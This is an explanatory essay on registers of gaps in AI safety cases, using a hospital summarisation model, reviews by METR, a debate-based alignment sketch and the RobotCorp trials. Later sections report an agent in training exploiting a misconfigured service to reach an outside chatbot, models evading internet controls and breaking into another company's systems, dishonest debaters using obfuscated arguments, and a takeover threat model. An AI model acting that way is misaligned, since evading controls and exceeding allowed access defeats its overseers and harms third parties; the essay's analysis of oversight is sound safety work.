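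### A review with access to the developer

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) shows how a closer exchange between developer and reviewer can resolve objections. Anthropic had argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe by acting against its developers' intentions. METR received the unredacted report on 11 February, asked more than two dozen questions and sent back a draft review two weeks later. Anthropic supplied a revised report on 3 March, and METR then dropped two significant issues and six minor ones. One of the dropped issues was that a central argument traced misaligned aims mainly to one stage of training, although they might also arise in others.

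The reviewers agreed with the overall conclusion but considered several of the supporting claims weak. One concerned a staff survey in which none of 16 employees believed that the model could be made into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. In the original answers, which Anthropic had published elsewhere, three employees had called this likely and two had thought it already possible. All five changed their answers after the company followed up with them. METR pointed out that the follow-up might have put pressure on them. It could raise this objection because the company had recorded the original answers as well as the final ones. In a later review of another Anthropic report, METR (2026) again questioned this type of evidence, citing research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to similar surveys.

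Publishing a list of assumptions also lets reviewers identify what is missing from it. Anthropic had listed the assumptions that would have to remain true for its conclusions to cover future models. In its review, METR wanted Anthropic to add that no other major AI developer uses a Claude model at scale, because other developers' safeguards might be less thorough.

All these improvements were to the report, and dropping an issue does not mean that the model became safer. Some of the evidence that satisfied the reviewers stayed private, so other readers cannot check it. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the review but did not use it, and its check led only to vaguer wording of one minor issue. Even so, readers would have more reason to trust a favourable review if the company had no veto.

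### Gaps that are cheap to admit

An author who decides what goes into a register can fill it with gaps that are easy to admit. D2 is easy for the hospital to admit if nearly all its notes are in English, because restricting the model to English notes then loses almost nothing. It would be much harder to admit that busy doctors seldom open the original notes, because the obvious remedy is to make them do so, which would use up the time that the hospital bought the model to save. A register with twenty entries like D2 would look very frank without giving anyone a reason to reconsider the purchase.

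Developers have a motive to do this. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), they have incentives to keep important information proprietary, and competition can push them to put speed ahead of managing risk. But DeepMind's list does not seem to consist of easy admissions, since it included the possibility that economic incentives would weaken the company's own oversight. DeepMind might have left out doubts about the scope of the claim for strategic reasons, because they would have required it to rewrite the case and not just run more tests. It might equally have overlooked them, and a reader who has only the list cannot tell which happened.

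To keep the developer's choice of topics from setting their agenda, reviewers can write their own list before they look at the developer's. The DeepMind reviewers recommend this for several steps, including identifying the ways a system could cause harm, the weakest parts of the argument and the risk that remains. Each reviewer works alone at first, and then the group compares lists. The developer then has to account for anything important that appears only on the reviewers' list.

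Independent lists also allow capture–recapture, which estimates the total number of gaps from the overlap between two lists. The ten doubts that DeepMind and its reviewers shared cannot be used for this, because the reviewers had read DeepMind's doubts before they compiled their own. Suppose instead that a developer knows of 20 gaps and that reviewers, working separately, find 15, including 10 of the developer's 20. If the developer lists everything, the estimated total is 20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30. Withholding eight of the ten shared gaps would make the developer's list look less complete, because it would contain 12 gaps with only 2 in common, and the estimate would rise to 12 × 15 ÷ 2 = 90.

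But a developer might instead hold back the ten gaps that outsiders did not find. It would then list 10, all of them also on the reviewers' list, and the estimate would be 10 × 15 ÷ 10 = 15. The two lists together contain 15 gaps, so they would appear complete. Comparison with an independent list therefore exposes a developer who hides gaps that outsiders can see, but it makes the register look more complete when the hidden gaps are known only to insiders. To find those gaps, reviewers need access to staff and internal records. The DeepMind reviewers suggest that a developer with good reason to keep evidence confidential should say that the evidence exists, explain its role in the argument and, where possible, show it to trusted reviewers.

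Independent review also takes time. The DeepMind reviewers needed three months for one round of comments and do not know whether a faster review is possible. Developers, meanwhile, are under intense commercial pressure to release. METR took about three weeks, with a cooperative developer and a case that already covered specific paths to harm.

### A duty to justify

A regulator could require every register to include certain assumptions, rather than letting developers choose which gaps to list. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) proposed an early version of this for regulation based on tests of dangerous abilities. Developers would have to publish the assumptions behind their tests and justify each one, and outside experts would review the justifications. If a justification was inadequate, development would have to stop.

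One list has three assumptions for existing models and seven for predictions about future ones. For an existing model, the developer has to assume that it has considered every relevant way the model could cause harm, that failure on a test task implies failure on the dangerous task it stands for, and that the testers got the best performance the model was capable of. If a register used these assumptions as headings, the developer would have to write something under each one, even the embarrassing ones, and experts could see where a justification was weak.

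The duty has a much greater effect than a voluntary list, which is also its main difficulty. The assumption that the developer has considered every relevant way to cause harm is D4 in another form. Barnett and Thiergart think a developer might be able to justify this assumption for deliberate misuse, because experts can study what malicious people would try. They expect justifying it to be substantially harder for models acting on their own, since a model may find ways to cause harm that no human has thought of. For future models of this kind, they say the assumption cannot feasibly be justified. Applied strictly, the duty would therefore stop the development of any model for which such risks matter.

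Supporters of a halt may think that result is correct, but anyone else would have a reason to soften the rule. Developers would also have a strong incentive to describe their models as incapable of acting alone. The rule also cannot cover assumptions that nobody has thought to require, and Barnett and Thiergart describe their own list as non-exhaustive. They still expected a rigorous list of assumptions to reduce false reassurance, whereas critics fear that registers will increase it.

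*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026), a later proposal, would require organisations to substantiate their claims, rely on a system only as far as the evidence allows, and give people an effective way to challenge and correct it. Assessors would ask for more evidence where errors are severe or hard to reverse, and would consider the alternatives. Completing a documentation checklist would not be enough. The supplier of the hospital's model would have to provide evidence of its abilities and known limitations, and the hospital would have to justify using it on its own patients. D1 would then be the hospital's responsibility even if the supplier had never mentioned it.

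Most developers have no such duty yet. In 2025, 12 companies published or updated plans for managing the risks of more capable models, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. These efforts remain largely voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to make some of them legal requirements.

### How a gap directs research

Known deficits can guide the search for evidence against a safety argument, as Hawkins and colleagues suggested. D3, for example, records the claim that the test results are trustworthy and notes that the graders' error rate is missing. An engineer can work out from this entry that the claim would be weakened if a second team found many serious omissions that the first team had passed. The engineer can also decide where such omissions are most likely, perhaps in the longest notes or in those graded at the end of the day. An engineer who asked only whether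 anything was wrong with the model would not know where to look first.

D4 gives less direction, but it does point to the list of failure modes, so the engineer can ask a second team to draw up its own list independently or compare the existing one with incident reports from similar systems.

A register usually contains more gaps than anyone has the resources to study. A study is useful to a decision only if its result could change that decision, so starting with the gaps rated most important can be a mistake.

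Suppose two hospitals are each deciding whether to use a model that summarises notes. Each expects the model to prevent 100 serious injuries a year by helping doctors see important facts sooner. Each has one gap in its knowledge, which may conceal a serious failure. All the figures are invented.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the gap conceals a serious failure | 30% | 10% |
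| Injuries a year if it does | 90 | 200 |
| Expected injuries a year from the gap | 27 | 20 |
| Net injuries prevented a year if the failure is real | 10 | −100 |
| Average injuries a year that a conclusive study would avoid | 0 | 10 |

Hospital A's gap is three times as likely to hide a serious failure, and the expected number of injuries is higher. But even if the failure is real, the model prevents 10 more injuries than it causes, so the hospital will use it either way. Studying the gap therefore has no value if the only question is whether to use the model.

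Hospital B would also use the model without a study, because it expects to prevent 100 − 20 = 80 injuries. But if the failure is real, the model will cause 100 more injuries than it prevents. A conclusive study has a 10% chance of revealing this and stopping the release, so on average it avoids 10% × 100 = 10 injuries a year. A study that would detect the failure only half the time, and never raised a false alarm, would still avoid 5. In general,

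value of a study = chance that it changes the decision × harm avoided by the change,

minus what the study costs.

A hospital seldom has to decide only whether to use the model. If Hospital A could use the results to repair the model, or to keep it out of the wards where it fails, the study would have some value. The value of studying one gap can also depend on the others. Suppose one hospital had both gaps. If it learned that A's failure was real, it would expect the model to cause 10 more injuries than it prevented (100 − 90 − 20 = −10), and would decide against using it. Studying A's gap would then avoid an average of 30% × 10 = 3 injuries a year, although the same study had no value when that gap was the only one.

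To turn a register with a column for importance into a research plan, the hospital would therefore also have to record what result for each gap would change its decision. If no result would change it for any gap, the hospital has already made its decision, and a reviewer should want to know that.

### From a list of holes to funded research

The closest thing to a published list of gaps that led to later work comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). In May 2025, AISI announced that its alignment team would write sketches of safety cases, leave the gaps in them visible, and pay researchers to fill them. It hoped that many of the gaps would be problems that specialists in other fields, such as theoretical computer science, could solve without first becoming experts on AI safety.

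*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) is one of these sketches. It concerns an imagined AI system that does research inside an AI company. Developers would train it through debate, in which two AI systems argue about the answer to a question and a human judges, in the hope that honesty is the winning strategy. Buhl and colleagues state that the argument is not strong with current techniques, and they list open problems in five areas. One of the supporting claims is that they have identified all the relevant failure modes in part of the argument, so even a sketch designed to show its gaps depends on something like D4.

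One of the open problems is that a dishonest debater might win with an *obfuscated argument*, which contains a flaw that neither side can find in a reasonable time. A month later, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) presented a form of debate that avoids the problem under certain assumptions. The result holds on average, so it does not guarantee that the judge can identify the correct debater on every question. The paper cites the sketch as a picture of what a complete safety case might look like, and says that it "has a lot more holes to fill". Buhl and colleagues had built their sketch around the new form of debate and described it as forthcoming, so publishing the gap did not prompt the work, which was already under way.

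There is better evidence that the sketch influenced later work. Its authors say that writing it gave them research ideas that became the basis of the alignment section of the institute's research agenda. The institute then set up a fund, the Alignment Project, with a published list of research questions. In February 2026, the UK government announced that the fund had reached £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and had awarded its first grants to 60 projects in eight countries.

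It is unclear how much of this would have happened without the sketch, and nobody appears to have traced individual grants back to it. According to UK AISI, the problems the sketch lists were not new. The sketch clarified exactly what researchers had to solve and what they could assume, which helps newcomers to the field but is a smaller contribution than discovering a gap.

The system in the sketch is also hypothetical. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises research on alignment safety cases for moving away from established safety engineering, where a safety case is used to manage hazards throughout a system's life. A list of gaps in an imagined argument may be very useful to theorists but no help to a hospital that already uses a model. There seems to be no published example of a developer listing a gap in the safety case for a real AI model, somebody studying that gap, and the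 result changing a decision about the model.

### Money follows the list

If lists do influence research, they may draw money away from whatever is not on them. The hospital can ask for a budget to collect notes for D1 or regrade summaries for D3, because it can describe the work and say when it will finish. It would struggle to justify the same sum for D4. After several rounds of funding, the hospital might know its listed gaps very well and be no better prepared for a failure that nobody had described.

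The Alignment Project illustrates the concern on a larger scale. UK AISI acknowledges that many of its alignment questions are about debate and related methods, and says it wants to bring other areas up to a similar level of detail. It also invites proposals on problems not on its list and refers applicants to other organisations' lists, which helps with problems that somebody else has noticed.

Effort would still be uneven without a list. UK AISI argues that researchers who cannot see how problems fit together choose those that are theoretically appealing or easy to test, and neglect others that matter more. A list can move money towards a neglected problem, although it can also draw money away from an unlisted one.

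Money spent on listed risks can also reduce unlisted ones if it pays for a general protection. Bengio and colleagues compare layers of protection for AI with measures against infectious disease, such as vaccines, masks and hand-washing. A vaccine protects mainly against its target disease, whereas hand-washing also protects against infections that nobody has identified. Someone who starts washing their hands because of one listed disease therefore gets some protection against unlisted ones too. Similarly, the Shuttle crews' photographs revealed more than foam damage.

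The hospital can take this into account when it chooses between remedies. Its listed gaps accounted for 1.0 expected serious harms per 100,000 summaries, and the estimates for D4 ranged from 0.1 to 20. Suppose the program that checks for missing allergies would prevent 0.5 of the listed harms and none of those under D4, while a rule requiring doctors to open the original notes would prevent 40% of all harms, including 0.4 of the listed ones. The program is better if the hospital counts only the listed harms, but the rule is better if D4 exceeds 0.25. On the pessimist's estimate of 20, the rule prevents 8.4 harms and the program 0.5.

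This assumes that doctors catch unlisted failures as often as listed ones. They may not, because a summary that plays down a nurse's observation gives a doctor no obvious reason to check it. If doctors caught only 5% of the unlisted failures, the rule would be the better choice only if D4 exceeded 2. Bengio and colleagues also warn that layers of protection are unlikely to be sufficient on their own.

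## What should a register contain when much is unknown?

In the hospital's first register, D4 has no importance rating and the decision "accept for now", so nobody acts differently because of it. Barrett and colleagues propose a residual-incomprehension register, which lists what one decision-maker does not understand about the safety case and would not allow an entry like D4.

### Two questions about each gap

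The decision-maker first records how well they understand an item: not at all, its role only, partially or fully. "Its role only" means they know what the item does in the argument but could not explain how it works. They then record whether the decision depends on understanding it.

If it does not, they note the gap and move on. Barrett and colleagues call this "felicitous ignorance", and give the example of an evaluation whose inner workings do not matter because the decision uses only its result. If the decision does depend on the gap, the decision-maker has three options:

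- resolve the gap;
- defer to someone who understands the matter, and state the grounds for trusting them;
- treat the gap as a reason not to decide.

The decision-maker can find items for the list by applying guide words such as "assumed" and "deferred" to each claim. They also write down any unease about the case, even if they cannot explain it. If investigation does not resolve the unease, it becomes a defeater.

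### The two trials

In the first trial, four people spent 12 weeks on a fictional company, RobotCorp, whose robots work alongside people. The company wanted an AI agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5 to write its product code. The team's top claim was that the agent had less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over three months. They defined unacceptable harm as a loss of more than $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty.

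Barrett and colleagues could not make a convincing case for using the agent throughout the company, so they restricted it to product development and added controls on the code and the robots. They also changed the decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to fund more work on the controls. They regard it as their main finding that trying to justify their understanding changed both the system and the decision.

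Each team member then filled in a register for one of four subjects: the safety argument, the system and its setting, the decision, or the choice of that decision over the alternatives. Three of the registers have ten entries in total, and the fourth is empty. The decision depended on seven of the ten entries. For one of the seven, the team member chose to defer and gave grounds. For the other six, the last column repeats the three options without choosing one. One of these six is the figure of 1 in 10,000, whose derivation the team member grasped "not at all". Under the method's own rules, these gaps should have held up the decision, but this was a rehearsal and no real decision depended on them.

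The team devised tests of understanding, such as asking the decision-maker to find an error that an expert had planted in the safety case, but nobody took the tests. The team had no evidence yet that the new controls worked, and the case was too immature for them to analyse residual risk.

The second trial concerned the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligent AI built with current techniques would cause human extinction. Barrett and colleagues sketched the argument and the decision it calls for, but ran out of time before filling in a register. There is therefore no evidence on how the register performs where the least is known.

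### Does the design solve the completeness problem?

Two items from the RobotCorp trial resemble D4. The first is in the team's list of defeaters, which is separate from the registers. The team objected to the claim that they had identified all residual risks, because continued use of the agent might change employees' behaviour in unforeseeable ways. They rated this doubt high in severity and noted that more evidence or better arguments could not resolve it.

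The second is a register entry on the agent's "non-enumerable failure modes". The team member partly understood these, and the decision depended on them. The stated reason for going ahead was that severity would be capped whatever the hazard turned out to be. For example, the robots would have physical limits that no code could override, so faulty code could do only limited damage.

Neither item shows which failures are missing, and a register of this type still contains only the gaps somebody thought of. The person who left the fourth register empty wrote directly below it that any evaluation might be inadequate if the team had failed to imagine the possible failure modes. This is the same doubt as D4, but expressed as unease rather than recorded as an entry.

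People can also answer the second question wrongly. One team member marked ignorance of the model's internal architecture as harmless and ignorance of its unlisted behaviours as decisive, but not understanding the model's internals is part of the reason people cannot list those behaviours.

To that extent, the design moves the completeness problem to the reader, who has to judge which gaps matter. If the reader defers to someone else, that may only pass the problem on. Barrett and colleagues imagine a chief executive who defers to a technology chief, who defers to a head of research, who defers to the safety engineers. Somebody in this chain has the missing knowledge for most gaps, but nobody has it for D4.

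The hospital can no longer "accept for now", which is an improvement. It cannot resolve D4 and has nobody to defer to about its content, so it must either refuse to use the model or make the decision depend less on which failures are missing. RobotCorp's team did the latter when they turned to physical limits.

### Additions that give D4 consequences

Barrett and colleagues describe how risk management changes as uncertainty grows. When people can foresee the possible outcomes, they list them and assign probabilities, but when they can foresee only the next step, they make sure that they could recover from a mistake. The hospital can treat D4 this second way.

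**Limits on use.** The hospital could limit harm from the missing failure, whatever it is, by beginning with a 90-day pilot in one outpatient clinic, at 50 summaries a day. Its estimates for all four gaps ranged from 1.1 to 21 serious harms per 100,000 summaries, so the pilot's 4,500 summaries would cause between 0.05 and 0.95 serious harms on average. At 1,000 summaries a day, the upper figure for the same period would be about 19.

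A limit may fail unnoticed if it is written down but no mechanism enforces it. RobotCorp's team raised this problem about a rule that kept the agent away from the safety case, because at that stage the rule was only a policy. The hospital's software could block a prescription until the doctor had opened the original notes, although it could not make the doctor read them. The hospital would probably have to design such limits itself. Barrett and colleagues recommend that AI developers tell customers under what conditions a safety claim holds, as suppliers of other safety-critical components do, but find that developers do not yet do so.

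Suppose the board will tolerate at most 6 serious harms per 100,000 summaries. The listed gaps account for 1.0, and the board reserves the other 5 for unlisted risk (D4). If D1 turns out to be worse than expected, the hospital must reduce that risk rather than draw on the reserve. The 5 is a policy choice, not an estimate, because the NASA margins come from rockets and do not apply to this model.

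According to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a forum post comparing company policies, Anthropic took a related precaution by designing its tests to trigger slightly below the levels of ability that worried it. Another early commentary, *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, suggested that OpenAI add a measure for unknown unknowns to its risk categories.

The board's limit also determines how much evidence the hospital needs before it expands the pilot. By the 3/*n* rule, the hospital would need 50,000 summaries without a serious failure to support a failure rate below 6 in 100,000. At 50 summaries a day, that would take 1,000 days. A pilot of 4,500 summaries with no serious failures would support only a rate below about 67 in 100,000, which is more than three times the pessimist's total.

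A strict limit therefore protects patients but slows learning. The hospital could partly avoid this conflict by running the model on another 1,000 notes a day without showing the summaries to doctors. It would then have its 50,000 summaries in about 50 days, although grading them at five minutes each would take about 4,200 hours. The hospital would still need the pilot to learn how doctors react to the model.

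**A record of new failure types.** Staff would log every misleading summary, however minor, with its type and date. Each month, the hospital would update its Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next failure will be of a new type. If that estimate falls from 25% after 40 failures to 5% after 80, the hospital has some reason to think that its list is becoming more complete.

But the figure could also fall because staff had become less attentive. The hospital could check this by mixing summaries with known faults into the sample and counting how many the graders catch, much as Barrett and colleagues would plant errors in a safety case. Ideally, someone outside the graders' team would devise the faults, since a team is unlikely to plant faults it cannot imagine.

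**Triggers for reopening the case.** In the RobotCorp case, any change to the model version, the surrounding software or the permissions would suspend the agent's right to add code to the product until somebody revalidated it. One team member noticed that the agent might become more capable as it grew familiar with the code and its reviewers, which would not set off the trigger.

This kind of trigger would also miss doctors in the hospital who gradually stop reading the original notes. The hospital could therefore check a sample of consultations and reopen the case if doctors had properly read the original notes in fewer than 90% of them.

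A trigger also needs a plan for harm already under way. RobotCorp's team noted that suspending the agent would not remove faulty code from robots customers had already bought. Similarly, if the hospital switches the model off, somebody still has to review the patients doctors treated based on its summaries.

A register should give each acceptance **an expiry date**. The RobotCorp claim covered three months, and the hospital could let its acceptance of D4 lapse after 90 days. The date is only a reminder if the model stays in use until someone objects. Doctors should instead return to the original notes unless the board renews its approval, so that someone has to make the case again.

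OpenAI has a weaker version of this rule. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the company has committed under European rules to consider at least every six months whether to update the safety reports on its most capable models. It must also revise a report if further training changes a model's abilities or new integrations increase the risk. The rule is weaker because it requires OpenAI to reconsider a document, whereas the hospital's permission to use the model would expire.

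### The revised hospital register

The new register adds the two questions from Barrett and colleagues to the four original entries. The board answers them for the pilot only.

| Entry | How far does the board grasp it? | Does the decision depend on it? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| D1: test notes from only two hospitals | Partially | Yes | Test the model on the clinic's own notes before the pilot |
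| D2: notes in other languages not tested | Not at all | No, as long as the software rejects such notes | Record the gap; test before lifting the restriction |
| D3: graders' error rate not measured | Partially | Yes | Have a second team grade a sample that contains planted faults |
| D4: list of failure modes may be incomplete | Not at all | Yes | Allow only the pilot, on the terms below |

D1 and D3 each lead to a study that the hospital must finish before the pilot starts. A limit on use makes D2 harmless for the pilot. D4 changes the most.

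| Part of D4 | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Importance | Not estimated | Blocks any use beyond the pilot |
| Reserve | None | 5 of the 6 serious harms per 100,000 that the board will tolerate |
| Limits on use | None | One clinic, 50 summaries a day, original notes open before any prescription |
| Record | None | Monthly count of new failure types, with the share of planted faults that graders caught |
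| Reopen the case if | There is an incident | A serious failure of an unlisted type occurs; the supplier changes the model; or doctors consult the original notes in fewer than 90% of sampled consultations |
| Expiry | None | 90 days, after which use stops unless the board renews its approval |
| Condition for wider use | None | 50,000 summaries without a serious failure, and no open trigger |

The revised entry still does not name a missing failure mode, but an auditor could now check whether the hospital was complying with the entry.

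The hospital should not rank D4 against the other entries in the usual way. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* proposes that developers prioritize doubts by how much each could damage the case, how likely it is to be justified, and how much work it would take to resolve. D4 might rank last, because no amount of work would fully resolve it. The limits have to apply from the first day, whatever D4's research priority.

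### Can an open doubt stop a release?

AI developers have begun to attach conditions to the training and release of whole models. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts nine companies whose policies include capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further and argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of ability.

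OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) covers AI development from training to release. A Japanese news report on it, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes three stages: research, use by staff, and public release. Before each new stage, OpenAI reviews both the model and its safeguards. If the evidence falls short, the company may stop training or withhold the release.

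An incident at OpenAI illustrates a trigger that does not depend on a list of failure modes. On 20 September, an agent in training exploited a misconfigured network service to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to check it three minutes later, but the job ran for about another two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it. The company then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. It now has a central system that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, and output also stops if that system fails. A monitor that looks for any contact with the internet can catch a route that nobody foresaw, but it would not catch a failure that involved no such contact.

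The clearest evidence that doubts can stop a release comes from the same month. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the company's Astra model was its first to reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI could still release it, but only with stronger safeguards. Later that month, OpenAI cancelled the release, as the Otago Daily Times reported in *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns*. The Stochastic Parrot's *OpenAI Canceled a Model That Didn't Quite Meet Its Own Bar* (2026), a survey of the press coverage, identifies the model as GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, and attributes the decision to researchers' concerns.

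Unresolved concerns can block a release, at least when the company's leaders agree with them. Under OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, an internal safety group recommends safeguards, which the leadership can approve or reject, with oversight from a board committee. No developer appears to have published a rule under which an open catch-all entry stops a release by itself.

Competition puts a company that adopts such a rule alone at a disadvantage. OpenAI has proposed that all leading developers show that their safeguards are adequate at each of a series of shared thresholds. But according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the proposal does not specify where the thresholds lie or how a developer would pass.

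### Ignorance as a reason to wait

Everything in the revised D4 assumes that the hospital can survive its mistakes and learn from them. Some critics of AI development deny that we could do the same with the most capable future systems. Barrett and colleagues divide the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* into four claims: current techniques can produce superintelligence, it would not be aligned with human survival, it would overpower human oversight, and the first lethal failure would be final.

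If these claims are right, the hospital's additions would be useless for such a system, because nobody would be left to renew an approval after 90 days or log a new type of failure. Limits on use would help only if the system could not get round them. In July 2026, OpenAI models evaded controls meant to keep them off the internet during a security evaluation and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Barrett and colleagues think this was more a security engineering problem than a new conceptual one, but it is still a reason to doubt that a cap on severity would hold.

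The size of the possible harm also makes small errors in an estimate intolerable. RobotCorp's target was a chance of less than 1 in 10,000, and nobody on the team derived it. If the harm were the death of all 8 billion people, a chance of 1 in 10,000 would mean 800,000 expected deaths. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* leaves open whether any practical method can provide the confidence that catastrophic harms would require. On this view, a register can record how little people know, but it cannot justify a release, and D4 should count as a reason to wait.

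Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that a country that halted frontier AI would forgo economic, scientific and medical benefits and risk falling behind countries that carried on. They counter that a country could leave a treaty and resume development, but nobody could reverse an extinction. Much of the evidence for the book's four claims is theory and analogy, because the systems do not yet exist.

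Developers would also never proceed if they had to wait until their lists were complete. One RobotCorp team member feared an endless series of decisions to fund more work, and expected that somebody would eventually have to choose despite lasting uncertainty. A decision to wait therefore needs its own register entry stating what would end the wait. The wait might end, for example, once a limit on the system has withstood determined attempts to break it.

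The case for waiting is strongest when the worst outcome would be intolerable even once and no limit would reliably contain a failure that nobody has described. The hospital's pilot does not meet these conditions, because its failures would affect the patients of one clinic and doctors could go back to the original notes. A model that might escape its developer's controls could meet both. For such a model, closing D1, D2 and D3 would not justify going ahead while D4 remained open.
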